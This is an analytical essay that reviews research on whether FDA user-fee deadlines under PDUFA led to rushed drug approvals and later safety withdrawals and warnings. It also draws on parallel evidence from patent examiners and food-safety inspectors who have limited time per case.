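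Standard drugs provide better evidence of the deadline's effect because their deadline moved. Under the 12-month goal, approvals clustered in month 12, with a hazard ratio of 11.7. After Congress and the FDA shortened the goal to ten months in 1997, the ratio for month ten rose from 0.4 to 7.8, while the ratio for month 12 fell to 3.8. A cause unrelated to the deadline would not explain this shift.

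The lull that the stopping model predicts after the deadline is less clear. For priority drugs, the approval hazard in month seven was still 11 times its level before deadlines were introduced, perhaps because the FDA finished some reviews a few days late. For standard drugs under the ten-month goal, the drop after the deadline was not statistically significant. Approvals also rose again about three months after each deadline, when reviews given the usual extension for a major amendment would be due, so some of these later approvals may also have clustered around a deadline.

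To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 novel drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They again compared approvals in the two months before the deadline with all others, this time adjusting for the disease treated, priority status, the year of submission, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. Drugs approved in those two months had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts, the letters and public advisories that the FDA and companies issue. The odds ratio for discontinued dosage forms, which had been significant in 2008, fell to 1.54 and was no longer significant.

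| Odds ratio, near-deadline against other approvals (95% interval) | Safety withdrawal | New boxed warning | Discontinued dosage form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, March 2008 | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) |
| FDA list, 2008, calculated from its counts | 2.2 (0.7 to 7.4) | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) | – |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012, intervals calculated from their standard errors | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

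The 2012 paper describes the odds ratio for boxed warnings as a ratio of probabilities, which slightly overstates the effect. If 5 percent of other drugs received a boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that 14.7 percent of near-deadline drugs did, or 2.9 times the share. The wide intervals are a much bigger problem. There were probably little more than a dozen withdrawals, which is very few for a model that estimates the effects of five characteristics and allows for differences among 137 disease categories. The odds of withdrawal might be anywhere from one and a half to thirty times as high for drugs approved near the deadline.

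Carpenter and colleagues also tried matching, comparing each near-deadline drug with similar drugs from the other group and dropping those with no good counterpart. This makes the results less dependent on how the statistical model treats very different drugs. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. If ten-month drugs had always been riskier, this comparison should have shown it. They report that the exact estimates varied with the method, but that none of their checks showed significantly *fewer* safety problems near the deadline. However, matching balances only recorded characteristics, and nobody recorded how worrying each application looked to its reviewers.

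Some evidence suggests how hurried reviews might lead to harm. In a sample of drugs approved from 1986 to 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee once deadlines applied. It also seemed less likely to consult one about drugs it approved just before the deadline, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The proposed explanation is that committee meetings and label negotiations come late in the review, so they are the first to be cut back when time runs short.

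The committee evidence is weak because the FDA tends to consult committees about difficult drugs, so fewer meetings could mean less scrutiny or fewer difficult drugs. Skipping committees has since become normal. Citeline's *US FDA's Breakneck Approval Pace Clashes With Advisory Committee Mandate* counted more than 100 novel drugs approved in two years, almost all without a committee meeting.

### Whether haste caused the problems

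Very few standard drugs were approved early, so the pattern among them is poorly explained by difficult applications taking longer, the obvious alternative to haste. Under the ten-month goal, the 2012 estimates for months eight and nine are zero, which means that the FDA approved no standard drugs in the sample in those months. The comparison group must therefore have consisted largely of drugs that took longer than ten months. The FDA's list supports this. Of the 19 drugs outside the near-deadline group that later received a boxed warning, 16 had gone through two or three review cycles.

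So, for standard drugs at least, the comparison is mostly between drugs that the FDA approved on the first attempt, just before the deadline, and drugs that it had sent back. This biases the result in opposite directions. The FDA sends drugs back because it has found problems, which should make the comparison group riskier and hide some of the harm from rushed reviews. But those drugs also got more months of study, and perhaps better trials or a more careful label, which should make them safer. If the second effect is larger, the studies may be measuring the benefit of another review cycle. The deadline would still have caused harm if it led reviewers to approve drugs that they would otherwise have sent back, but not if the drugs approved just before it had fewer visible problems.

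The studies also leave out drugs that the FDA never approved. Carpenter and colleagues explain that data on these are patchy and that the FDA risks less by refusing a drug before the deadline, since refusal hands the work back to the company. So their analysis can't show whether deadlines also produce hasty refusals.

Two studies from 2017 covered overlapping periods and reached different conclusions. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted from late November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. Its authors included Lanthier and Nardinelli, who signed the FDA's letter in 2008. By July 2016, 11 of the drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither outcome was associated with how close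 to the goal date the FDA approved the drug, as RAPS also reports.

A drug was more likely to get a new boxed warning if it already had one at approval (a ratio of 3.88) or had received a priority review (3.51). Schick and colleagues conclude that later safety problems can't be seen in the data available during review and so might not be avoidable. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested things that are easy to count, such as the size of the clinical trials. These may be a poor guide to whether a reviewer with another month would have noticed a suspicious liver result.

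Their finding on deadlines is also not decisive, because eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, just as they were in 2008. Schick and colleagues' data also begin too late to include three of the five near-deadline withdrawals on the FDA's list (the cholesterol drug Baycol, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the antibiotic Raxar), whose applications the agency received in 1996. Reviews may have been most rushed in the early years, while the FDA was adjusting to the new deadlines, but three drugs could also fall in those years by chance.

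Downing and colleagues did find an association. They studied all 222 novel drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and followed them until February 2017. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for products approved near the deadline (interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. That group contained 52 products approved within 60 days of the deadline, according to a summary on a BMJ blog.

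Schick and colleagues looked at withdrawals and boxed warnings, while Downing and colleagues also counted FDA safety communications, which are public notices about a newly recognised risk. Of the 123 events Downing and colleagues counted, 61 were boxed warnings, three were withdrawals and 59 were safety communications. More events make an effect easier to detect, but many of the added ones were less serious. Downing and colleagues also included biological products, which had nearly twice as many events as other drugs. Schick and colleagues could have missed a 90 percent increase, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

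Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as those with longer reviews. This counts against the idea that dependence on user fees has made reviewers lenient with all drugs. It may only mean that straightforward applications are reviewed quickly. But it also suggests that the risk comes from having too little time for a particular drug, rather than from a short review in itself.

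More recent studies of drug safety address slightly different questions. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a 2022 analysis of drugs for rare diseases, found, as Schick and colleagues did, that a boxed warning at approval predicts serious safety changes later. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, from December 2021, sorts antibody drugs by total review time. Total time is a poor measure of deadline pressure, because eight months is late for a priority drug but early for a standard one.

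Repeating the 2008 test on recent drugs would be hard, because there may be fewer and fewer drugs to use as a comparison group. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that review times largely reflect the FDA's goals. The FDA met its goal date for all 48 novel drugs that its drug centre approved in 2019, and says it approved most of its 2023 drugs on or before their goal dates. Some of these approvals came well before the goal date. But if reviewers finish most reviews in the last few weeks, a drug's approval date is weak evidence of whether its review was unusually rushed.

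### Surges where there is no deadline

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around dates that no law or agreement sets as deadlines. They collected about 8,000 approvals since 1980 from the United States, the European Union, several European countries, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of those elsewhere, compared with about 8.5 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

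Approvals also surged at the end of the month. American approvals were about 45 percent more common after the 20th than in either of the two earlier ten-day periods, and the difference was slightly larger abroad. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in America or Europe. This contrast helps check whether the holidays explain the surges, though Cohen and colleagues count Japan among the countries that widely celebrate Lunar New Year, and Japan moved its new year to 1 January in 1873.

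The American dates come from FDA records. For other countries, Cohen and colleagues used the first date a commercial database listed the drug as registered or launched, which shows less exactly when the regulator decided. The size of the surge is therefore less certain abroad than in the United States.

They suggest that reviewers like to finish pending work before a new month, a new year or a holiday. A formal annual target would not explain the December surge in the United States, because the FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September. Regulators also approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year.

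Cohen and colleagues also found that drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of suspected side effects than drugs approved in other months, after allowing for the disease and the year of approval. This was true in both the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved at the end of the month also had more reports. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, reports for each December drug rose by about another 10 percent.

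Side-effect reports are much more common than withdrawals but much less reliable. Doctors, patients and companies submit them, and drugs taken by more people get more reports. Adjusting for how widely Americans used each drug did not remove the December effect. But with the fullest set of controls, the American December estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Even this may overstate its precision, because the analysis counts a drug once for every disease it treats, and the statistical correction groups observations by disease rather than by drug.

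Cohen and colleagues tested whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in their biological target, and had not been under review for unusually long. Adjusting for priority status did not change the side-effect results.

Companies might also time risky applications so that decisions fall due in December, when reviewers are busy. To do this, they would have to submit standard drugs in February and priority drugs in June. Cohen and colleagues used American submission dates to work out when the FDA was due to decide on each drug. Drugs *due* for a decision in December had no more side-effect reports than others, and if anything slightly fewer, so companies' timing is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers may still have chosen which applications to finish in December, perhaps for reasons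 not recorded in any database.

### What the December surge means for PDUFA

The surge in approvals in countries with different review rules suggests that some rushing would happen without PDUFA. If reviewers hurry to finish pending applications anyway, abolishing goal dates would not stop them, and comparisons of American drugs may overstate the harm caused by those dates, because some of it comes from rushing at particular times of the year.

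The FDA received the application for the painkiller Celebrex on 30 June 1998 and approved the drug on 31 December, the end of both its six-month review clock and the calendar year. Celebrex later received a boxed warning. Carpenter and colleagues would attribute any haste to the goal date, and Cohen and colleagues to the end of the year. Including both dates in the same statistical model would help to separate their effects.

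The December surge can't explain the 2012 timing results, however, because it wouldn't make approvals pile up 12 months after submission under one rule and ten months after submission under the next. Cohen and colleagues accept that formal deadlines also cause rushing. Their findings lend some support to the claim that rushing harms quality, because they found a similar association in a different setting with far more data. But the findings weaken the idea that formal deadlines are the only source of pressure, or that a regulator without them would take equal care over every drug.

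Cohen and colleagues also estimate the harm from the December rush. About 77 drugs a year were approved in December in the United States and the European Union, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 side-effect reports each. If each December drug had 20 percent more, that comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports. In the American data, 7.6 percent of reports involved a death, so the extra reports imply about 1,400 deaths for each year's December drugs. Valuing each life at $885,000, a deliberately low figure, puts the loss at $1.2 billion. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000 lives and $8 billion a year.

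Cohen and colleagues call these assumptions conservative, and some are, such as the assumption that regulators would have approved the same drugs anyway, only with better labels and doses. But they also count every additional reported death as one that more careful review would have prevented. A report shows only that someone suspected the drug, and the patient may have died of the disease. If December drugs differ from others in some way that the checks missed, the true number of preventable deaths could be close to zero. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that faster approval could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious, but they see no reason for regulators to be less cautious only in December.

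They propose two remedies. One is to smooth out approvals by capping each month's total at twice the average of the previous 11 months. In the United States the cap would rarely matter, because December approvals are on average 1.95 times those of other months, just under the limit. In the other countries the ratio is 2.9, so the cap would postpone many approvals. Postponement would improve safety only if someone used the extra weeks to review the drug again.

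The other remedy requires that second look. Drugs approved just before the end of the month, the end of the year or a long holiday would go into a "holding tank". Reviewers would re-examine them, in early January for example, before they went on sale. This would delay useful drugs by a few weeks but would give reviewers a chance to correct a hurried label or dose. The FDA could adapt the remedy to goal dates by re-examining drugs approved in the last days of the review clock. It would then have to decide whether the first approval or the final clearance counted as meeting the goal. If the final clearance counted, reviewers would face the same rush a few weeks later.

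## Drug safety before and after user fees

Comparing near-deadline drugs with other drugs can't reveal a change that affected both groups equally. If user fees had made FDA reviewers slightly less demanding with every application, both groups would have become riskier. To look for such a change, researchers have compared drugs from before and after 1992, and fast reviews with slow ones. Economists have also asked whether earlier access to new drugs was worth any loss of safety.

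Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the drop to PDUFA, with most of that effect in its first five years, and the rest to a slower decline that had begun well before the Act.

### Counting withdrawn drugs

The simplest test of safety is to count the drugs that later left the market because they were dangerous. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) summarises a 2005 study by Berndt and his co-authors, which found that about 2 to 3 percent of novel drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, both before and after the Act. Newer drugs had had less time to be withdrawn, so the economists compared how long drugs from the two eras stayed on sale after launch. The difference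 was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

They acknowledge that the test would probably miss a real difference. They would have needed about 750 drugs on each side of 1992 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 3 to 6 percent, but their approval data covered 662 in total. The result also depends on the dividing date. Congress passed the Act in late 1992, but it took effect during 1993, and changing the date moves several drugs from one group to the other.

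GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) gives a more worrying picture. It found that 3.10 percent of drugs approved in the eight years before the Act were withdrawn, compared with 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after it. But within the later period, the rate rose from 1.56 percent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34 percent for those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support this comparison. The percentages fit two withdrawals among 128 drugs and seven among 131, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. However, the 1997 to 2000 rate does not include the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and which left the market two years after the report.

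Counting new boxed warnings as well as safety withdrawals gives researchers more events to study. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, cites a 2014 study that found both had increased since the Act. However, the FDA may also have become more willing to add warnings, which would raise the count even if the drugs were no more dangerous.

### Counting side effects

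Reports of serious side effects are a more sensitive test than withdrawals. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied reports to the FDA about 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. The drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions in their first two years, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that partly funded her work. A ten-month shorter review was associated with 12 percent more serious reports and 11 percent more deaths.

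Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used the same kind of reports for 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and found no significant association with review time. The drug company AstraZeneca partly funded the study, though Grabowski and Wang say they designed and interpreted it independently.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Converting Grabowski and Wang's coefficients into the effect of a review ten months shorter makes them comparable to Olson's.

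| Change in reports when a review is ten months shorter (95% interval) | Serious reactions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | +12% | +11% |
| Grabowski and Wang, effect proportional to months | +6% (−2% to +15%) | +11% (0% to +22%) |
| Grabowski and Wang, effect proportional to the logarithm of months, for a cut from 27 to 17 | +4% (−4% to +13%) | +6% (−6% to +19%) |

Olson's estimates fall inside all four intervals. For deaths, one version of Grabowski and Wang's model gives a statistically significant estimate almost identical to hers. They prefer the logarithmic version because a few very long reviews, one of 122 months, can distort the other. The association with deaths also disappeared when they looked only at drugs submitted after the Act. These are reasonable grounds for their choice, but their data are consistent with both Olson's 12 percent increase and no increase.

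Both studies have to account for the FDA reviewing its most novel drugs fastest. In Grabowski and Wang's model, priority drugs had about 2.6 times as many reports of serious adverse events as otherwise similar standard drugs. A researcher who ignored novelty would blame fast review for risks that came from the drugs.

Comparisons of drug safety before and after user fees also have to account for where a drug was first sold. Until the mid-1990s, most new drugs went on sale in Europe and elsewhere before they reached the United States, so the FDA could learn from foreign patients' experience. Grabowski and Wang found that a drug launched abroad a year before its American launch had about 20 fewer reports of serious adverse reactions a year in the United States than a drug launched there first, against an average of 60.

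Whether to adjust for launch order depends on the question. Faster American reviews are one reason more drugs now reach American patients first, so adjusting for launch order removes from the estimate part of the harm that speed may have caused. The adjustment makes sense for judging whether reviewers were less thorough, but it understates the programme's effect on patients.

Grabowski and Wang attributed their disagreement with Olson's earlier papers mainly to her omission of foreign launches and boxed warnings at approval. Her 2008 study includes both and still finds an association between faster review and more reports of adverse reactions, so those omissions don't fully explain the disagreement. Another possible reason is how each study measured drug use. Grabowski and Wang had yearly sales to pharmacies and hospitals, while Olson relied on household surveys, which can miss drugs given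 mainly in hospitals. If such a drug was also reviewed quickly, it would seem to have too many reports for its measured use, and the excess would be wrongly attributed to review speed. Grabowski and Wang also included biological products, which Olson's earlier work left out.

### What earlier access was worth

Even if faster reviews did some harm, patients may have gained more from getting useful drugs sooner. Philipson and colleagues tried to measure the harm and the benefit in the same units.

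They first estimated how long each drug's approval would have taken without PDUFA by extending the earlier trend. Then they projected American sales of 284 drugs over 15 years on patent and calculated how much the value of those sales would fall if they started later, discounting future money at 3 percent a year. The delay lowered the value from $1,149 billion to $1,134 billion. At that discount rate, a 1.3 percent loss corresponds to an average delay of about five months.

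After subtracting production costs and user fees, companies gained about $11 billion. The gain to patients is harder to estimate because sales data show what people paid for a drug, but not how much more they would have paid. In the low case, patients gain $7 billion, all of it after the patent expires and cheaper copies appear. In the high case, they also gain while the drug is on patent, for $19 billion in all. Adding the companies' gain brings the total to between $18 billion and $31 billion.

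Philipson and colleagues then divided these totals by $100,000, one estimate of the value of a year of life, to get 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. These figures are converted from dollars rather than measured from how long patients lived. More than a third of the dollar gains went to companies. At $300,000 per life-year, the top of the range they considered, the same gains convert to only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years.

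Philipson and colleagues may understate the benefit of speed, because they assume that a drug arriving five months late also stays in use five months longer. But they may overstate the benefit for drugs that mostly replaced older treatments. They acknowledge that a fuller calculation would subtract the value of those treatments.

To estimate the harm, they counted the deaths in side-effect reports to the FDA for nine drugs submitted after the Act and later withdrawn. They found 3,252 deaths and used each patient's age and sex to convert them into about 55,600 lost life-years. They call this an "extreme upper bound" because it assumes that the drugs caused every reported death, helped nobody, and would never have reached the market without the Act.

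These assumptions exaggerate the harm, but the total is not an upper bound, because most side effects go unreported. The total also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, and about 16,000 reported hospitalisations that did not end in death. Philipson and colleagues concede that these hospitalisations could outweigh the benefits of faster review if each were counted as a large enough harm.

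In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) estimated the harm at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion and suggested that the FDA had probably been too cautious before 1992. The high estimate of the harm is nearly as large as the low estimate of the gain. The 2008 published version of the original study widened the estimated gain to $14 billion to $31 billion, before subtracting any harm.

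### How one drug changes the answer

Vioxx was a widely used arthritis painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 reported deaths from it. A later critic of their study replaced that figure with an estimate based on how often Vioxx patients had heart attacks.

David Graham and colleagues published the estimate in the *Lancet* in 2005. They compared members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers. They then used the number of Vioxx prescriptions nationwide to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks. If 44 percent were fatal, 38,720 to 61,600 people died. At 16.2 lost years each, the average in Philipson and colleagues' data, Vioxx alone caused the loss of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years, far more than the supposed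 upper bound for all nine drugs.

With these figures, the critic found that PDUFA had caused a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. The $1 billion figure depends on mismatched discount rates, because it compares harm discounted at 9 percent a year with a gain that the 2005 study discounted at 3 percent. Discounting both at 3 percent gives a loss of about $17 billion, even with the lowest estimate of deaths and the highest estimate of the gain. Discounting both at 9 percent, with Philipson and colleagues' dates for the deaths, makes the gain and the harm roughly $30 billion each.

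The next table shows how many Vioxx deaths would cancel the whole gain from faster review, at a 3 percent discount rate and ignoring the other eight drugs.

| Value of a life-year | Deaths that cancel an $18 billion gain | Deaths that cancel a $31 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 14,500 | 25,100 |
| $300,000 | 4,800 | 8,400 |

Every figure in the table is between the number of reported deaths and Graham's estimates. Systematic reviews have found that, for some kinds of drug, 94 percent of side effects go unreported. If that were true of Vioxx deaths, 1,349 reports would mean about 22,500 deaths. That would be enough to cancel the low gain, but not the high gain if a life-year is valued at $100,000.

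One drug can therefore decide whether the programme looks beneficial. On Graham's lower estimate, Vioxx accounts for about 95 percent of the life-years lost to all nine drugs. A study that ended in the summer of 2004 would have missed Vioxx and found a large net benefit. Counting withdrawals has the opposite weakness, because it gives Vioxx the same weight as Raxar, an antibiotic with 13 reported deaths.

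Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, disputed the death estimate, saying that these were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model. Graham and colleagues did not count individual deaths, and they extended results from one health plan to the whole country. When a drug causes deaths from a common disease such as heart disease, the only way to count them is to compare death rates, because no doctor can tell which of a hundred fatal heart attacks a painkiller caused. The 16.2 years may be too high, because it assumes that the people who died would otherwise have had a normal life expectancy.

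More seriously, neither calculation shows what the FDA would have done with Vioxx without PDUFA. The critic recognises this. Philipson and colleagues assume that the FDA would have refused every withdrawn drug, to make the estimated harm as large as possible. That assumption matters a great deal with the much higher death estimates. At $100,000 a life-year and a 3 percent discount rate, the deaths cost $48 billion to $76 billion. PDUFA would have to be responsible for between a quarter and two-thirds of that cost to cancel the gain from speed.

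PDUFA may have been responsible for the deaths from Vioxx, since the FDA approved the drug just before the review deadline. But a slower review would have prevented the deaths only if the application contained enough evidence of heart attacks for a careful reviewer to find, and if the FDA had then refused the drug or added a warning that doctors followed. If the FDA would have approved the same drug with the same label a few months later, PDUFA is responsible for few of the deaths.

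### More staff or less time

Grabowski and Wang use a curve, on which risk rises as review time falls, to show the opposing effects of deadlines and extra staff. A deadline moves the FDA along the curve towards more risk, while extra staff lower the risk at every review time. Their data show only the combined effect.

The effect of user fees on review speed is easier to isolate. Carpenter et al. (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), Carpenter says that the effect of staffing was visible several years before PDUFA, and that tests for any further effect of the Act were "unrevealing".

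This is compatible with Berndt and colleagues' estimate that PDUFA caused two-thirds of the fall in approval times, because their estimate includes the effect of the staff that the fees paid for. But the relationship between staff numbers and approval times can't hold indefinitely. GAO reports that drug-review staff grew by about 1,000 between 1993 and 2001. At 3.3 months per hundred staff, that would have cut approval times by 33 months, more than the 28 months they averaged just before the Act. The deadline clearly had some effect of its own, since approvals moved from month 12 to month ten when the goal did. Extra staff may explain most of the fall in average approval time, while the goal date influences the month in which the FDA decides.

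No comparable study separates the effects of added staff and time pressure on safety. Olson found little association between user fees and side effects once she had adjusted for review speed, and AHRQ infers in its summary that any harm comes mainly through speed. But a review can take 12 months instead of 22 because more people worked on it or because the team ran out of time. Only running out of time should make the review shallower, and Olson's estimate averages the two cases.

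GAO found signs that reviewers sometimes dealt with a shortage of time by sending applications back. The FDA approved 54 percent of standard applications in the first review cycle in 1998, but only 37 percent in 2001. Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more cycles so that the agency could meet its goals. Sending applications back delays good drugs, but it also lets a hurried reviewer avoid approving a doubtful one. This may be one reason the safety studies find only small differences.

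The FDA gained some of its extra capacity for drug review by cutting other work, as the theory of deadlines predicts. Between 1992 and 2000, full-time-equivalent staff for drug and biological reviews rose from 1,277 to 2,346, while staff for everything else at the FDA fell from 7,736 to 6,571. To collect fees, the agency had to maintain its own spending on drug review, and for years Congress did not fund its staff's pay rises. The FDA cut other programmes to cover the difference and inspected fewer makers of medical devices. The cost-benefit studies leave out any harm from those cuts. The National Academies concluded in 2006 that even within the drug centre, the added staff had gone largely into shortening reviews and related work, including meetings with companies.

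To separate the effect of staffing from the effect of deadlines, a researcher would need to know how many hours reviewers spent on each application, or find a deadline that changed while staffing stayed the same. The 1997 renewal shortened the review goal for standard applications to ten months, but it also gave reviewers a large new workload of meetings with companies, which makes the deadline's effect hard to isolate. The ten-month goal also did not cover 90 percent of standard applications until fiscal 2002, so most of the drugs behind GAO's high withdrawal rate for 1997 to 2000 went through review before the goal fully applied.

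## Experiments and natural experiments on reviewers' time and pay

In the drug studies, reviewers' hours, deadlines and funding all changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. This is easier in studies of other kinds of reviewer, where the time they had or who paid them changed for reasons unrelated to the cases they reviewed. The most useful studies are of American patent examiners and Indian pollution auditors. Neither job is much like drug review, so it matters which parts of each result depend on the job.

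### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. She reads the application, searches for similar earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), and writes to the applicant with any objections. An application may wait years for a decision, but an examiner spends only 19 hours on it on average. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse has to grant the patent.

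The office sets the hours for each application according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7 for the same application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so an examiner who had always been lenient would not distort the result. Supervisors hand out applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

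| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | The same, allowing for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
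| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68 percent of the applications overall, so even the smaller estimate of 10.3 percentage points is a large effect. The smaller estimate is also safer, because examiners become more lenient in their first few years whatever their grade, and most of the early promotions happen in those years.

The pattern between promotions is harder to explain by seniority. An examiner's grant rate jumps when she is promoted and eventually drifts down if she stays at the new grade. By her ninth year at GS-14, it is more than 5 percentage points below its level when she arrived. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build objections in the time they have, until another promotion cuts that time and sets them back. If examiners grew lax with age, or if higher pay made them complacent, the rate should keep rising between promotions,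 because they continue to age and get pay rises within each grade.

Examiners also changed how they worked. Obviousness is the most laborious ground for refusal, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and argue that an ordinary expert would have combined them. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of grounds for rejection that were obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of around 45 percent. The examiner's share of the prior art cited in granted patents fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. This second drop suggests that examiners searched less, though the measure is crude and leaves out every application that failed.

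More grants could be an improvement if junior examiners were refusing good inventions. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these, 44 percent succeeded at both offices. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those granted by GS-7 examiners. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they also found that owners were less likely to renew patents granted after these promotions, and that later patents were less likely to cite them.

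That 7-point drop in the average understates how weak the extra patents were, since most of the patents granted at GS-14 would have been granted at GS-7 too. If the extra grants were 15 to 25 percent of the total, they must have succeeded at both foreign offices roughly 30 to 45 points less often than the rest. This rough calculation assumes that promotion had the same effect on applications filed abroad as on others, and the 7-point drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 points.

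The main rival explanation is reduced supervision. A senior colleague has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, and the last two promotions in the table remove that check. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that left the formal check in place. Among examiners whom Frakes and Wasserman could follow from GS-11 to GS-14, the rate had risen 6.2 points by the time they first reached GS-13.

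Supervisors might have relaxed informally before then. Frakes and Wasserman reply that a shirking examiner would have no particular reason to cut back on checking for obviousness. This is not very convincing, because someone avoiding work might well drop the hardest part first. Their better reply is that supervisors would have to relax abruptly at each promotion and then slowly tighten again to produce the observed pattern.

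Whether the office should allow more time is a separate question. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours a GS-7 examiner gets would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. On a fixed budget, it would also lengthen the queue. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) includes the objection that only an irrational person would expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that longer examinations may cost more than they save, because few patents end up in court and judges can look closely at those that do. Frakes and Wasserman calculate, however, that the savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries.

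Lemley's argument is much weaker for drugs. A court can cancel a bad patent, but nobody can reverse a fatal side effect.

### From patents to product review

The patent study is about hours of work rather than calendar months, so it applies to drug review only when a deadline or a tight budget reduces the work done on each file.

Even then, the effect probably wouldn't be the same size in FDA review. Halving a review of 20 to 45 hours removes basic searching. An FDA team spends thousands of hours on a novel drug, so it may lose less from a modest cut. The team also has several specialists, who are more likely to notice one another's omissions.

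Hurried drug reviewers may also make a different kind of mistake from hurried patent examiners. Granting is easier for a patent examiner, because she must justify a refusal but needs almost no justification to approve. An FDA reviewer has no such default, and she can meet the goal date by sending the application back. A shortage of time could therefore lead the patent office to approve too many applications and the FDA to refuse too many.

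The finding that seems most likely to carry over is the kind of work reviewers drop. Patent examiners cut back on objections that required them to connect several documents. A drug reviewer who suspects a liver problem may similarly have to connect evidence from laboratory results, animal studies and a few patients who left a trial early. If she runs short of time, she will still complete the required forms, but this slower work may suffer.

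### Inspectors near the end of a shift

Time pressure can also build up within a single day. Ibanez and Toffel (2019), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited 3.2 percent fewer violations with each additional inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on*. They cited 5.1 percent fewer on visits that might keep them past the end of their shift. The workload wasn't always heavy, since the paper's online supplement lists 1,790 days on which an inspector made only one visit.

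Inspectors also cited more violations at a kitchen when the one they had visited just before had a poor or worsening record.

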